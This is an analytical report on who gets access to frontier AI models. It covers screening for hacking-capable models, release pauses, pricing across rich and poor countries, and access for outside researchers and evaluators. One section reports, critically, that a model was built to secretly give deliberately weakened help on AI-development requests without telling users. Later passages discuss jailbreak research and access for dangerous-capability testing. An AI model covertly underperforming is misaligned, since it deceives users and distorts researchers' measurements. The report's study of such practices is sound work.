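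By comparison, Anthropic's ordinary customers used Claude Security with Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The comparison is rough because the two sets of flaws may differ in severity, but these companies were repairing their own code and had staff to do it. Repair capacity seems to have mattered at least as much as access to the strongest model. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations at the start, and in August added a fund of $35 million in Claude credits, which can help with writing patches but cannot be used to pay volunteers.

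### Defenders outside the programmes

An organisation without access still benefits when its suppliers repair their products. A water company, for example, gets safer versions of Windows and Firefox, but nobody else will examine the control software that a local contractor wrote for it in 2009. If the company installs updates slowly, it may even be slightly worse off for a time, because published repairs also help attackers find the flaws.

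Three security organisations, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, concluded in a joint report that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. According to the news site CyberScoop, they were concerned that attackers would use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than anyone could patch them.

Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode told SecurityBrief that "attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". His company had just been admitted to Anthropic's programme and had a product to sell, but he has a point. Honest security firms have to wait for approval, which criminals can try to avoid by finding a stolen account. His argument is weaker for abilities that only a closed model has, because criminals without such an account have to wait too.

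### Admitting a misuser or refusing a defender

Any admission rule lets in some people who will misuse the model and refuses some who would have used it well. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a hacking model and 20 of them intend to misuse it. The provider scores each application for trustworthiness, using evidence such as the applicant's employer and past work, and admits everyone who scores above a cut-off.

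| Cut-off | Legitimate applicants refused | Misusers admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 14 |
| Middle | 998 | 6 |
| High | 3,992 | 2 |

A higher cut-off keeps out more misusers but also refuses more legitimate applicants, because the two groups' scores overlap. A self-taught researcher with no employer can look much like a criminal with a new account, and a well-prepared spy can look like a consultant. Raising the cut-off from low to middle refuses about 100 more legitimate applicants for each extra misuser it keeps out. From middle to high, the number rises to about 750. The high cut-off is therefore better than the middle one only if one misuser would do more harm than about 750 legitimate applicants would prevent.

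Some refused misusers will turn to a stolen account or an open-weight model instead. If half of them do as much damage that way as they would have done with access, the high cut-off turns away about 1,500 defenders for each misuser it stops.

Several lenient checks can together refuse as many legitimate applicants as one strict check. If seven independent checks each pass 95% of legitimate applicants, only about 70% pass all seven (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). A provider that looks at each check separately may not notice that it is refusing about 30% of the people it wants to admit.

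Better evidence can help providers refuse fewer legitimate applicants and admit fewer impostors. Phoning an applicant's supposed employer, for example, would help a provider tell a real consultant from a false one. Tiers of access also make either mistake less harmful, because a provider can help an applicant it is unsure about with repairs while withholding exploits.

### The pause of November 2026

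On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic also restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. The pause on general release has no fixed end date, and Anthropic is separately delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

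Anthropic had faced a similar difficulty in June. On June 2 it said it knew of no safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge. A week later it released Fable 5 with strong but imprecise classifiers, and sent security professionals whom the classifiers blocked to a verification programme. The November pause suggests that this compromise does not work well enough for the next models.

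A pause keeps out every misuser, but it also refuses every legitimate member of the public. The loss is moderate for now because Fable 5.2 remains available, so users miss only what a newer model would add. The pause covers general release, so Anthropic can still give new models to vetted organisations first. If it does, the gap between those organisations and everyone else will grow for as long as the classifiers fall short.

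A pause by one company prevents little misuse if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes that responsible practices at one company will put pressure on others to adopt them, and also proposes legislation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so companies can easily decline to take those steps while keeping their voluntary commitments.

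### Proposals for tiered access

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict particular tasks. Nearly anyone in a supported country can use their strong general-release models, and only people who want help with hacking or advanced biology have to prove who they are. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a proposal from a small American foundation, describes three tiers and would restrict access to whole systems instead.

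| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Education and training | Anyone, even anonymously, often as open weights |
| AI for Exploration | Research and development | Registered users, with stricter identity checks as capability rises |
| Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations, with full logging |

Assessors would assign each system to a tier based on its capability, its autonomy, the danger of the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. If these indicate different tiers, the highest would apply. Autonomy has five levels, from a system that only answers prompts to one that can acquire resources or create other agents. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to certify the tiers so that developers do not grade their own products.

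The proposed tiers could exclude a very large number of people, although independent certification would remove an obvious conflict of interest. On a strict reading, Fable 5.2 belongs in the top tier because it is a frontier model, so a novelist or a small accounting firm would have to work for a vetted organisation to use it. A coding agent that works alone for hours could also be placed in that tier because of its autonomy. Restricting tasks instead would spare these users, but it depends on classifiers that can tell one task from another, and Anthropic has found such classifiers inadequate in its unreleased models.

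Kembery and Reed's proposal, which asks companies to commit in advance to rules for granting and revoking access, could work with either approach. It would be more useful to refused applicants if the rules also set a deadline for decisions and provided a second review. A company could publish how many people applied, how many it refused and how many refusals it later reversed. A high reversal rate would suggest that the screening is too strict, though a low one might only mean that few people appealed.

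## Exclusion by price and usage limits

Someone who passes every check still has to pay, and the strongest models are expensive by the standards of most of the world.

### How providers charge

Providers charge software developers by the token, a word fragment. Output, which is everything the model writes, usually costs about five times as much as input, which is everything it reads. Output includes the reasoning that many models write before they answer, so a model that reasons at length can cost more per task than a rival with the same list price. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, an average web page takes up about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF form about 125,000.

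Anthropic and OpenAI charge less to customers who can wait and more to those who want faster answers. Anthropic halves the price of requests sent in bulk for later processing. OpenAI takes 30% off some requests if it may take up to two hours to answer, and 40% off if it may take up to eight. Anthropic's fast mode generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price, and OpenAI's Ultrafast mode costs three times the standard rate on its GPT-6.2 models, rising to six times in March 2027. A student with little money can therefore save by running a job overnight, but will wait longer than a company that can afford the faster modes.

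Even wealthy customers cannot buy unlimited use straight away. Anthropic sorts its API customers into Start, Build and Scale tiers with successively higher rate limits, and customers who need more than Scale allows must contact the sales team.

Most individuals who pay buy a subscription instead. A monthly fee gives them an allowance, often with a weekly limit. When they reach the limit, they can wait, switch to another model or buy credits for further use.

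### The cost of one task

Suppose an AI agent repairs a fault in a program in 40 steps. At each step it rereads the relevant code and its own earlier work, about 50,000 tokens, and writes 5,000 more. The whole task uses 2 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens. Its cost as a share of monthly income is

(*I* × *p*ᵢ + *O* × *p*ₒ) / *M*,

where *I* and *O* are the millions of input and output tokens, *p*ᵢ and *p*ₒ are the prices per million, and *M* is monthly income. On Claude Fable 5.2 the task costs 2 × $8 + 0.2 × $40 = $24.

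The table uses round figures for median monthly income per person: $3,000 in a rich country, $300 in a middle-income country and $30 in a poor one. These roughly match the United States, Brazil and Uganda at market exchange rates. Market rates are the right ones to use because the providers set these prices in dollars.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of the task | Rich country | Middle-income country | Poor country |
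|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $24.00 | 0.8% | 8% | 80% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $24.00 | 0.8% | 8% | 80% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 / $20 | $12.00 | 0.4% | 4% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.30 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.30 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 / $1.50 | $0.80 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 2.7% |

These are list prices from early December 2026, except Luna's, which comes from a slightly earlier OpenAI list. Google Cloud doubled the price of Carbon on December 1, when a promotion ended, so the same task cost $6 the day before. Haiku costs five times as much for any prompt over 100,000 tokens, which would raise its $0.30 to $1.50 if the prompt at every step were that long.

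A careful developer can pay less than the table suggests. Agents resend much of the same text at each step, and providers charge very little to reread text they have recently processed. If Fable 5.2 could reuse 1.6 million of the 2 million input tokens, the task would cost about $12 instead of $24, which is still 40% of a month's income in the poor country.

Even in the rich country, one such task every working day would cost about $500 a month at full price, or 17% of the median income. A firm in Brazil that can charge a client $200 for the repair will gladly pay $24 for it, so these prices mainly exclude people who would use a model to learn, to look after their own affairs or to start something that does not yet earn money.

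How much people lose by not having the strongest model depends on their work. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5, which is half the price of Fable 5.2, for most everyday tasks. On FrontierCode, a programming test, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%. The gap was wider on the Remote Labor Index, which uses projects that freelancers had been paid to do. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% there and Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%. A student doing coursework probably loses little by using the less expensive model, but a freelancer competing for difficult projects could lose a lot.

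### How Anthropic rationed Fable 5

When Fable 5 returned on July 1, 2026, Anthropic let paying subscribers spend up to half their weekly limit on it at no extra cost. They were to pay with usage credits after July 7, but Anthropic moved that deadline to July 12 and then to July 19. The blogger Willison (2026) recalls that Anthropic originally set a deadline because it was short of computing power. The company wanted to know how much demand and capacity there would be before committing to a low price for subscribers.

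Anthropic then gave subscribers different access depending on what they paid. From July 20, people on the Max plan and premium Team seats could keep using up to half their weekly limit on Fable 5. Those on the cheaper Pro plan and standard Team seats had to pay for all their Fable 5 use with credits, and received a one-time credit of $100. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so the agent task above would have cost $30, and the credit would have covered three such tasks.

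Competition seems to have helped the Max subscribers. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made the planned cut-off untenable, because few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. Competition did less for Pro subscribers, who paid less and so had less spending to move to a competitor.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, the same rules still apply to Fable 5.2, apart from temporary launch offers, and the free plan includes no Fable model. OpenAI has set similar limits. Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra came with ChatGPT's $100 and $200 plans and its business plans, with a cap on messages. In the poor country used as an example, $100 is more than three months' income.

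The shortage of computing power was probably real. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand still exceeds supply, and it puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A weekly limit spreads the shortage over everyone on a plan, including people with urgent work. Credits let urgent work continue, but only for people who can pay.

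### Falling prices and expensive new models

Epoch AI estimated in a September 2026 article by David Roodman and Lynette Bye that the price of any given AI ability falls 13-fold a year on average. The price of answering a question on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy fell much faster, from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling vary widely with the test and the method. In an older analysis, Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and warned that the fastest falls might not last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and noted that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks had come from using more expensive models.

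New models do not get steadily cheaper in the same way. The next table gives the cost of the same agent task on successive models or price lists from 2026.

| | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's top model | $12.00 (GPT-5.6 Sol, promotional price) | $24.00 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| OpenAI's low-priced model | $0.64 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | $0.30 (GPT-6 Luna) |
| Anthropic's top public model | $30.00 (Fable 5.1) | $24.00 (Fable 5.2) |
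| Anthropic's low-priced model | $3.00 (Haiku 4.5) | $0.30 (Haiku 5.5) |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | $6.00 (November, promotional price) | $12.00 (December) |

The price gap between the two ends of OpenAI's range has therefore grown. Before GPT-6, the task cost about 19 times as much on OpenAI's top model as on Luna, and it now costs 80 times as much. Part of the change comes from the promotion on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also sells a model priced in between, GPT-6.2 Sol, on which the task costs $6.

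The two trends fit together if we think of low prices as arriving after a delay. Suppose that people can comfortably spend 1% of a month's income on the task. In the rich country that is $30, so people can use Fable 5.2 today. In the middle-income country it is $3, so the price has to fall eightfold first. If prices fall 13-fold a year, that takes log 8 / log 13 ≈ 0.8 years, or about ten months. In the poor country it is 30 cents, so the price has to fall 80-fold, which takes about 20 months. If prices fall only 5-fold a year, the two waits are about 15 and 33 months.

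By then the rich country will be using something better, so people who have to wait will always be behind, even though the models they get keep improving. A 20-month-old model may be adequate for schoolwork or letters to a landlord. The delay is worse for someone defending a small company's network, because attackers with more money can use newer models right away.

### Who uses the models

AI use rises with national income. In Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025, Singapore's share of Claude use was about 4.6 times its share of the working-age population, while India's was about a quarter of its population share and Nigeria's about a fifth. Across countries, 1% more income per person was associated with about 0.7% more use per person. Microsoft, which counts a broader range of AI tools, estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the Global North used them in the second half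 of 2025, compared with 14% in the Global South.

Price cannot explain all of this exclusion, because the main chatbots have free versions. Many people have no internet connection. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 94% of people in high-income countries were online in 2025, compared with 23% in low-income countries. Other people live where the provider does not offer its service. Google says it sells its AI Pro subscription in more than 150 countries and territories, so location restrictions exclude far fewer people from that plan than the lack of a connection does.

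Language affects AI use even after adjusting for social and economic differences between countries. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra and colleagues (2025) found that the share of people using AI was about 20% lower than expected in countries where most people speak languages with little text for models to learn from.

A user's language can also raise the price. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Developers have since improved their tokenizers, but a user whose language needs three times as many tokens still pays three times as much for the same document and reaches any token limit after a third as much text.

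In a Pew Research Center survey from early 2025, about half of American adults with a university degree had used ChatGPT, compared with 18% of those who had not studied beyond high school. ChatGPT had a free version, so schooling, type of work and interest in the tool probably explain more of the gap than the subscription price does.

These studies measure whether people use AI and how much, but not how many people would use the strongest models if they could afford them, where price should have the greatest effect. The trend is somewhat encouraging. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) found that by May 2025 ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, though from a much lower starting point.

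### Free versions and national plans

OpenAI tested the effect of price fairly directly in India. In August 2025 it introduced ChatGPT Go there for 399 rupees (about $4.60) a month, when its standard Plus plan cost 1,999 rupees. The company said its paying subscribers in India more than doubled in about a month. It later gave new Indian users a free year of Go and extended the plan to other countries. Many people in India evidently wanted to pay for more than the free version offered but could not justify the price of Plus. However, Go did not give them the usage allowance or the models of the more expensive plans.

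Discounts for particular countries work better for subscriptions than for the API. A provider can limit how much each subscriber uses, but a discounted API account would attract resellers, who could use it to serve customers anywhere in the world. This may be why all three companies list the same dollar prices for a developer in Kampala as for one in San Francisco.

Google's developer API has a free tier that charges nothing for input or output up to a limit. It includes Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google describes as its most capable Flash model for agents, but not Gemini 3.1 Pro or most of the discounted bulk processing. A student could build a working app on the free tier, but perhaps not run one with many users.

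Google uses what free users send to improve its products, but does not do this with paid content. Paying developers therefore get more privacy as well as higher limits, while the people who can least afford to pay have to decide whether to send a medical letter or a client's file when it may be used this way. Advertising can also help fund access. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT for American users on the free version or the Go plan.

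Research credits help a smaller group. OpenAI has offered academics and other researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, which at today's prices would pay for about 41 of the agent tasks on GPT-6.2 Astra. That is plenty for a pilot study but too little for an experiment that needs hundreds of runs for a reliable average.

### Whether open weights would cost less

These prices partly reflect the hardware that a large model needs wherever it runs, even if its weights are free to download. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in half a byte, takes up 500 gigabytes. Holding the weights alone requires at least seven AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and in practice eight. At $30,000 each, eight chips cost $240,000, before the rest of the server and the electricity.

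A person who owned those chips would also leave most of their capacity unused. Suppose that renting eight of them costs $16 an hour. A single user who receives 50 tokens a second gets 180,000 tokens an hour, at about $89 per million. A company that serves hundreds of people at once might produce 10,000 tokens a second from the same chips, or 36 million an hour, at about 44 cents per million. Individuals therefore benefit from open weights mostly by using models that others host.

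Hosts of open-weight models compete with one another because any of them can run the same file, while resellers of a closed model depend on its developer. CloudPrice, a price tracker, listed GPT-6 Astra on one Amazon Bedrock service at OpenAI's own price of $10 and $50 per million tokens, and on another at 10% more.

Competition saves more money on some models than on others. In the comparison below, the small-model prices are for the same agent task, and the large-model prices are the UK AISI figures given earlier for a simulated network attack.

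| Task | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Agent task, small models | Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, $0.30 | Gemma 4 31B, $0.31 |
| Full-length simulated attack, large models | Opus 4.6, $85 | GLM-5.2, $46; DeepSeek V4 Pro, $1.19 |

The Gemma figure uses prices that the tracker LM Market Cap listed around May 2026, so a host may charge less now. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their small models for about as little as hosts charged to run Gemma, Google's downloadable model, so closed access does not prevent low prices. Among the large models, GLM-5.2 saved the user less than half the cost and DeepSeek's model saved nearly 99%. The models also differ in ability, so part of the saving comes from using a less capable model.

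Open-weight models can also lower the prices of closed models. Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) linked Google's July launch of three efficient models to a surge in the use of open models, which can cost less. People who use only closed models may therefore benefit from open-weight ones.

For people with an ordinary gaming computer, smaller open-weight models are an alternative. They have no weekly limit, and prompts stay on the user's computer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. But a $2,000 card equals more than five years' income in the poor country, where a hosted model at 30 cents a task is far easier to afford.

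Publishing the weights of a frontier model would help some people more than others. Suppose that computing accounts for $10 of Fable 5.2's $24 price and that competition among hosts would eliminate the rest, including the money that now pays for training the next model. In the rich country, the price of the task would fall from 0.8% of a month's income to 0.3%, a difference few people would notice. In the poor country, it would fall from 80% to 33%, which most people still could not afford. The middle-income country would gain the most new users, because the price there would fall from 8% to about 3%, and people who could afford the task only occasionally could use it every month.

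## Access for outside researchers and auditors

Researchers need some kinds of access to closed models that providers do not sell. With an ordinary API account, they can send prompts and read the answers, so they can measure how often a model gets medical questions wrong, but they usually cannot find out why or learn what the model could do without its safeguards.

### What an ordinary account leaves out

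Different studies need different things that a provider may withhold.

| What may be missing | A study that fails without it |
|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Estimating how likely a model is to give a rare, dangerous answer |
| Internal states | Looking for signs that a model represents a statement as false while asserting it |
| The model without safeguards | Measuring how much it could help someone attack a network |
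| Fine-tuning | Testing whether a little extra training brings back behaviour the developer had removed |
| A fixed version | Repeating another group's experiment after the provider has retired the model |
| Related models that differ in one respect | Finding out whether size or training method produces an ability |
| Details of the training data | Telling whether a model worked out an answer or had already seen it |
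| Usage data | Counting how many people ask a chatbot about their symptoms |
| Permission to attack the safeguards | Searching for jailbreaks |

Safeguards can prevent outside researchers from measuring what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but scored about the same as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers detected the tasks and passed them to Opus 4.8. An outsider who ran the tests on Fable 5 would mostly have been testing the older model.

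Output probabilities help researchers study rare behaviour, which sampling often misses. Before it writes each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a model would write a particular dangerous sentence once in 10,000 attempts. A researcher who asks 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). If the provider reveals the probabilities, the researcher can calculate how likely the sentence is by multiplying those of its tokens, even if the model never writes it during testing. This works only for wording the researcher has already thought of, so sampling is still needed.

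### How access shapes research

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts researchers' access into five kinds: sampling a model's answers, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying those internals, and receiving supporting material such as training data and related models. Modifying the internals lets a researcher switch off one component and see what the model can no longer do.

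They then checked how researchers had gained access to the models studied in 66 AI safety papers. In the table, alignment means making models behave as people intend, interpretability means explaining how models work internally, and robustness means making models withstand attacks and unfamiliar inputs.

| Research area | Papers | API only | Own organisation's model | Open-source model | Several routes |
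|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 25 | 0 | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| Alignment | 19 | 0 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Robustness | 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Only six papers relied on an API alone, and five of those were evaluations, which mostly measure behaviour from the outside. Company researchers used in-house models for 26 of their 37 papers, while academics had such access for one of their 18.

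The sample overstates the companies' share of research, because Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five AI organisations and added others that cited them. It also cannot include studies that researchers abandoned for lack of access, though the pair's interviews with 12 researchers help to fill that gap. Seven of the 12, all working mainly in universities, said that access often decided which projects they pursued. One wanted to study how models keep track of what variables such as *x* and *y* stand for, but the open models did this unreliably and the closed models that did it well could not be studied closely enough. Open-weight models have improved greatly since then, but the same difficulty returns whenever a new ability appears first in a closed model.

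Eight of the 12 complained about missing information. Bucknall and Trager cite an author who tried to explain a model's odd behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it on people's ratings of its answers. After publication, several credible sources told the author that the developer had not, so the explanation no longer held. The observations were still sound. This is typical of work done through an API, because researchers can establish what a model does more easily than why it does it.

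Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" with more functions than the commercial one. It would provide output probabilities, fine-tuning, families of related models, continued access to old versions, and information about each model's size and training. Vetted researchers would get the more sensitive functions. For ordinary customers, OpenAI has since moved away from two of these proposals by winding down self-serve fine-tuning and retiring models sooner.

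### Company programmes in 2024 and now

In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) compared the access offered by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. Some subsidised API use or invited outsiders to test models before release, mostly on risks the developers already considered important. Researchers often could not obtain versions of a model without the later safety training, or examine the filters around it. None of the six developers shared information about usage trends.

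The developers also chose the researchers, so they could favour projects that matched their own priorities or threatened their business less. Even a company acting in good faith will invite biologists if it worries about biological weapons, and may never reply to a sociologist who wants to know whether its chatbot gives worse advice in Bengali.

Access has improved in some ways. Anthropic now lets outside evaluators test versions of its models with and without harmlessness training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. It also runs a bug bounty, which pays people for finding ways around its safeguards. Its verification programmes relax some blocks for approved biologists and security professionals. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released figures on how people use their models, though outsiders generally cannot use the underlying conversations to answer their own questions.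 OpenAI's research credits reduce the cost of ordinary access but do not give researchers access to anything beyond it.

Access to documents can matter as much as access to models. METR's reviewers thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after reading examples withheld from the public, but they saw those examples only because Anthropic chose to share them.

### Three levels of access for dangerous-capability tests

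Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define this in practical terms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches them to phrases in the code.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information they receive | When it might suit | Phrase in the EU code |
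|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black box" | Send prompts and read answers, sometimes with safeguards off | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model | "Best practice" |
| AL2, "grey box" | Also see output probabilities and some internal states, and fine-tune on their own data | Substantial | A significant jump in ability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3, "white box" | Also see and change all internal states, and test the classifiers separately | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results | "More innovative" processes |

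In the researchers' own reading of the code, "best practice" is the lowest of the three access levels, so a company could give an evaluator little more than the ability to prompt a model and still use the phrase. Anthropic's evaluators can test a model that hasn't had harmlessness training, but this is still black-box access unless they can also inspect the model's internals.

More access can help evaluators avoid both missed dangers and false alarms. An evaluator who sees only a refusal may wrongly conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability, but fine-tuning can reveal whether the ability is there. An evaluator with more time and context can also repeat a test that gave a surprising result before reporting it.

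The information that companies give evaluators varies as widely as the access they give to the model. At a minimum, a company might only confirm that its own test results agree with the evaluator's, as OpenAI once did for METR. At most, it would share its full test reports and transcripts, so the evaluator could check whether the company had tried hard enough to bring out the dangerous ability being tested.

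Time is the third part of the proposal. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A week is enough to run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but rarely enough to design a new test, find its faults and run it again. A longer period can delay a release, and the developer may change the model in the meantime, so the evaluators' report might cover a version that nobody will use. A short second check of the final version would reduce that problem.

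### The hidden limit on Fable 5

Outside researchers usually assume that the model they are testing is performing at its full ability. Anthropic undermined that assumption when it released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On page 13 of the system card, it disclosed that the model would give deliberately weakened help with developing frontier language models, and that users would not be able to tell.

The original wording, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, included examples such as requests for help designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective, for example by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal calculations. Fable 5's other new safeguards openly passed requests to Opus 4.8.

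Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the companies it worried about most were the most willing to break those terms.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for the secrecy in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way round it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, the company said, with very few false positives.

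The company expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the original text quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post by the blogger thezvi. The effect on a few users could still be large. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic and received all the weakened answers, the limit would affect about 30% of their requests. Large AI companies probably send more than a proportional share of traffic, which would lower that percentage, but it might well be higher for a small group that studies how to train models.

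The hidden limit could distort research results. In a hypothetical test, a university group gives 100 programming tasks to Fable 5, which would normally solve 80% of them. The limit applies to 30 of the tasks and halves the model's success rate on those to 40%. The group measures 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68% and so understates the model's ability. If Anthropic had visibly blocked the 30 tasks, the group could have reported 80% on the other 70 and listed the blocked ones separately.

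Critics raised this problem within hours. According to Understanding AI, some feared the policy would stop academics from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest. Nathan Lambert, an open-model developer who writes Interconnects, said he could not trust Fable 5 in his own field. He also asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it did for biology and hacking.

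Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering everyone else. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour. Thezvi, however, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic's wish to keep others from developing frontier models with Fable 5 was legitimate, even if partly commercial, but that the secrecy was a serious mistake.

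Anthropic ended the secrecy on the evening of June 10. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that users would see when a flagged request went to Opus 4.8 and that API customers would get a reason for the refusal. It warned that the change might produce more false positives. Anthropic kept the restriction on AI development, although Willison thought dropping it entirely would be much better. Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust.

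Visible blocks are better for research even if they stop more harmless work, because a researcher can count them and look for another model. Outsiders also depend heavily on disclosure. In this case they learned of the limit because Anthropic had published it, and with ordinary accounts they would have struggled to tell a deliberately weakened answer from one that was simply bad.

### The fear of a ban

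A researcher looking for jailbreaks behaves much like an attacker. Both send hundreds of variations of a forbidden request, so a provider that counts flags per account will notice both. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers enforcing their terms could suspend or close evaluators' accounts, and that few developers had an adequate appeals process. A doctoral student who loses an account halfway through a study may have to start again with another model. A professor who also uses the account for teaching may decide not to risk the study.

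A safe harbour is a promise not to punish research that follows agreed rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues, asked developers for protection against both lawsuits and account suspensions. Only protection against suspension helps a student whose account an automated system would otherwise close overnight, while a researcher whose university lawyers fear a claim for breach of contract needs the promise not to sue.

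By August 2024, some developers had included safe harbours in their rules for reporting security flaws. Harrington and Vermeulen concluded that legal risks might still discourage research despite these protections. They recommended broader protection and a faster appeals process for researchers. Rules written for security flaws may not clearly cover someone who shows that a chatbot discriminates between job applicants, because discrimination is not a software flaw in the usual sense.

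Anthropic's bug bounty offers something close to a safe harbour for testing the company's safeguards, because it invites people to attack them. The security verification programmes of Anthropic and OpenAI are less relevant because they help approved professionals use a model to test other systems, rather than protect critics who test the model itself.

A criminal could claim to be a researcher after being caught, but registration in advance would make this harder. A university could vouch for the project, name the accounts involved and state which safeguards the team plans to attack. The provider could then send flags from those accounts to a reviewer before closing the accounts, and could still act at once if someone began attacking a real company. Researchers without a university would need another organisation to vouch for them, or they would be excluded again.

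### Deeper access and the risk of leaks

Deeper access carries risks. Output probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and design. Someone who tests the classifiers directly will learn their weaknesses, and a dishonest evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan an attack. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Bucknall and Trager add that even revealing a model's size could encourage competitors to build one as large.

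Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with precautions that other industries already use. Evaluators could read sensitive documents in a secure room on the company's premises, under escort. The company could give them accounts that expire automatically and open only the files they need, and it could log everything they do. The need for staff to arrange all this may be a more persistent obstacle than the danger of a leak.

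Researchers can also study a model's internals without receiving a copy of its weights. A team could have the provider's computers switch off one component, run 500 prompts and return only the change in the score. OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy tools, has proposed that auditors write their tests on mock versions of a system and then run them remotely on the real one. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about how much such methods could do, and one expected them to reveal much of the model's architecture anyway. Some of the more advanced privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use on large models.

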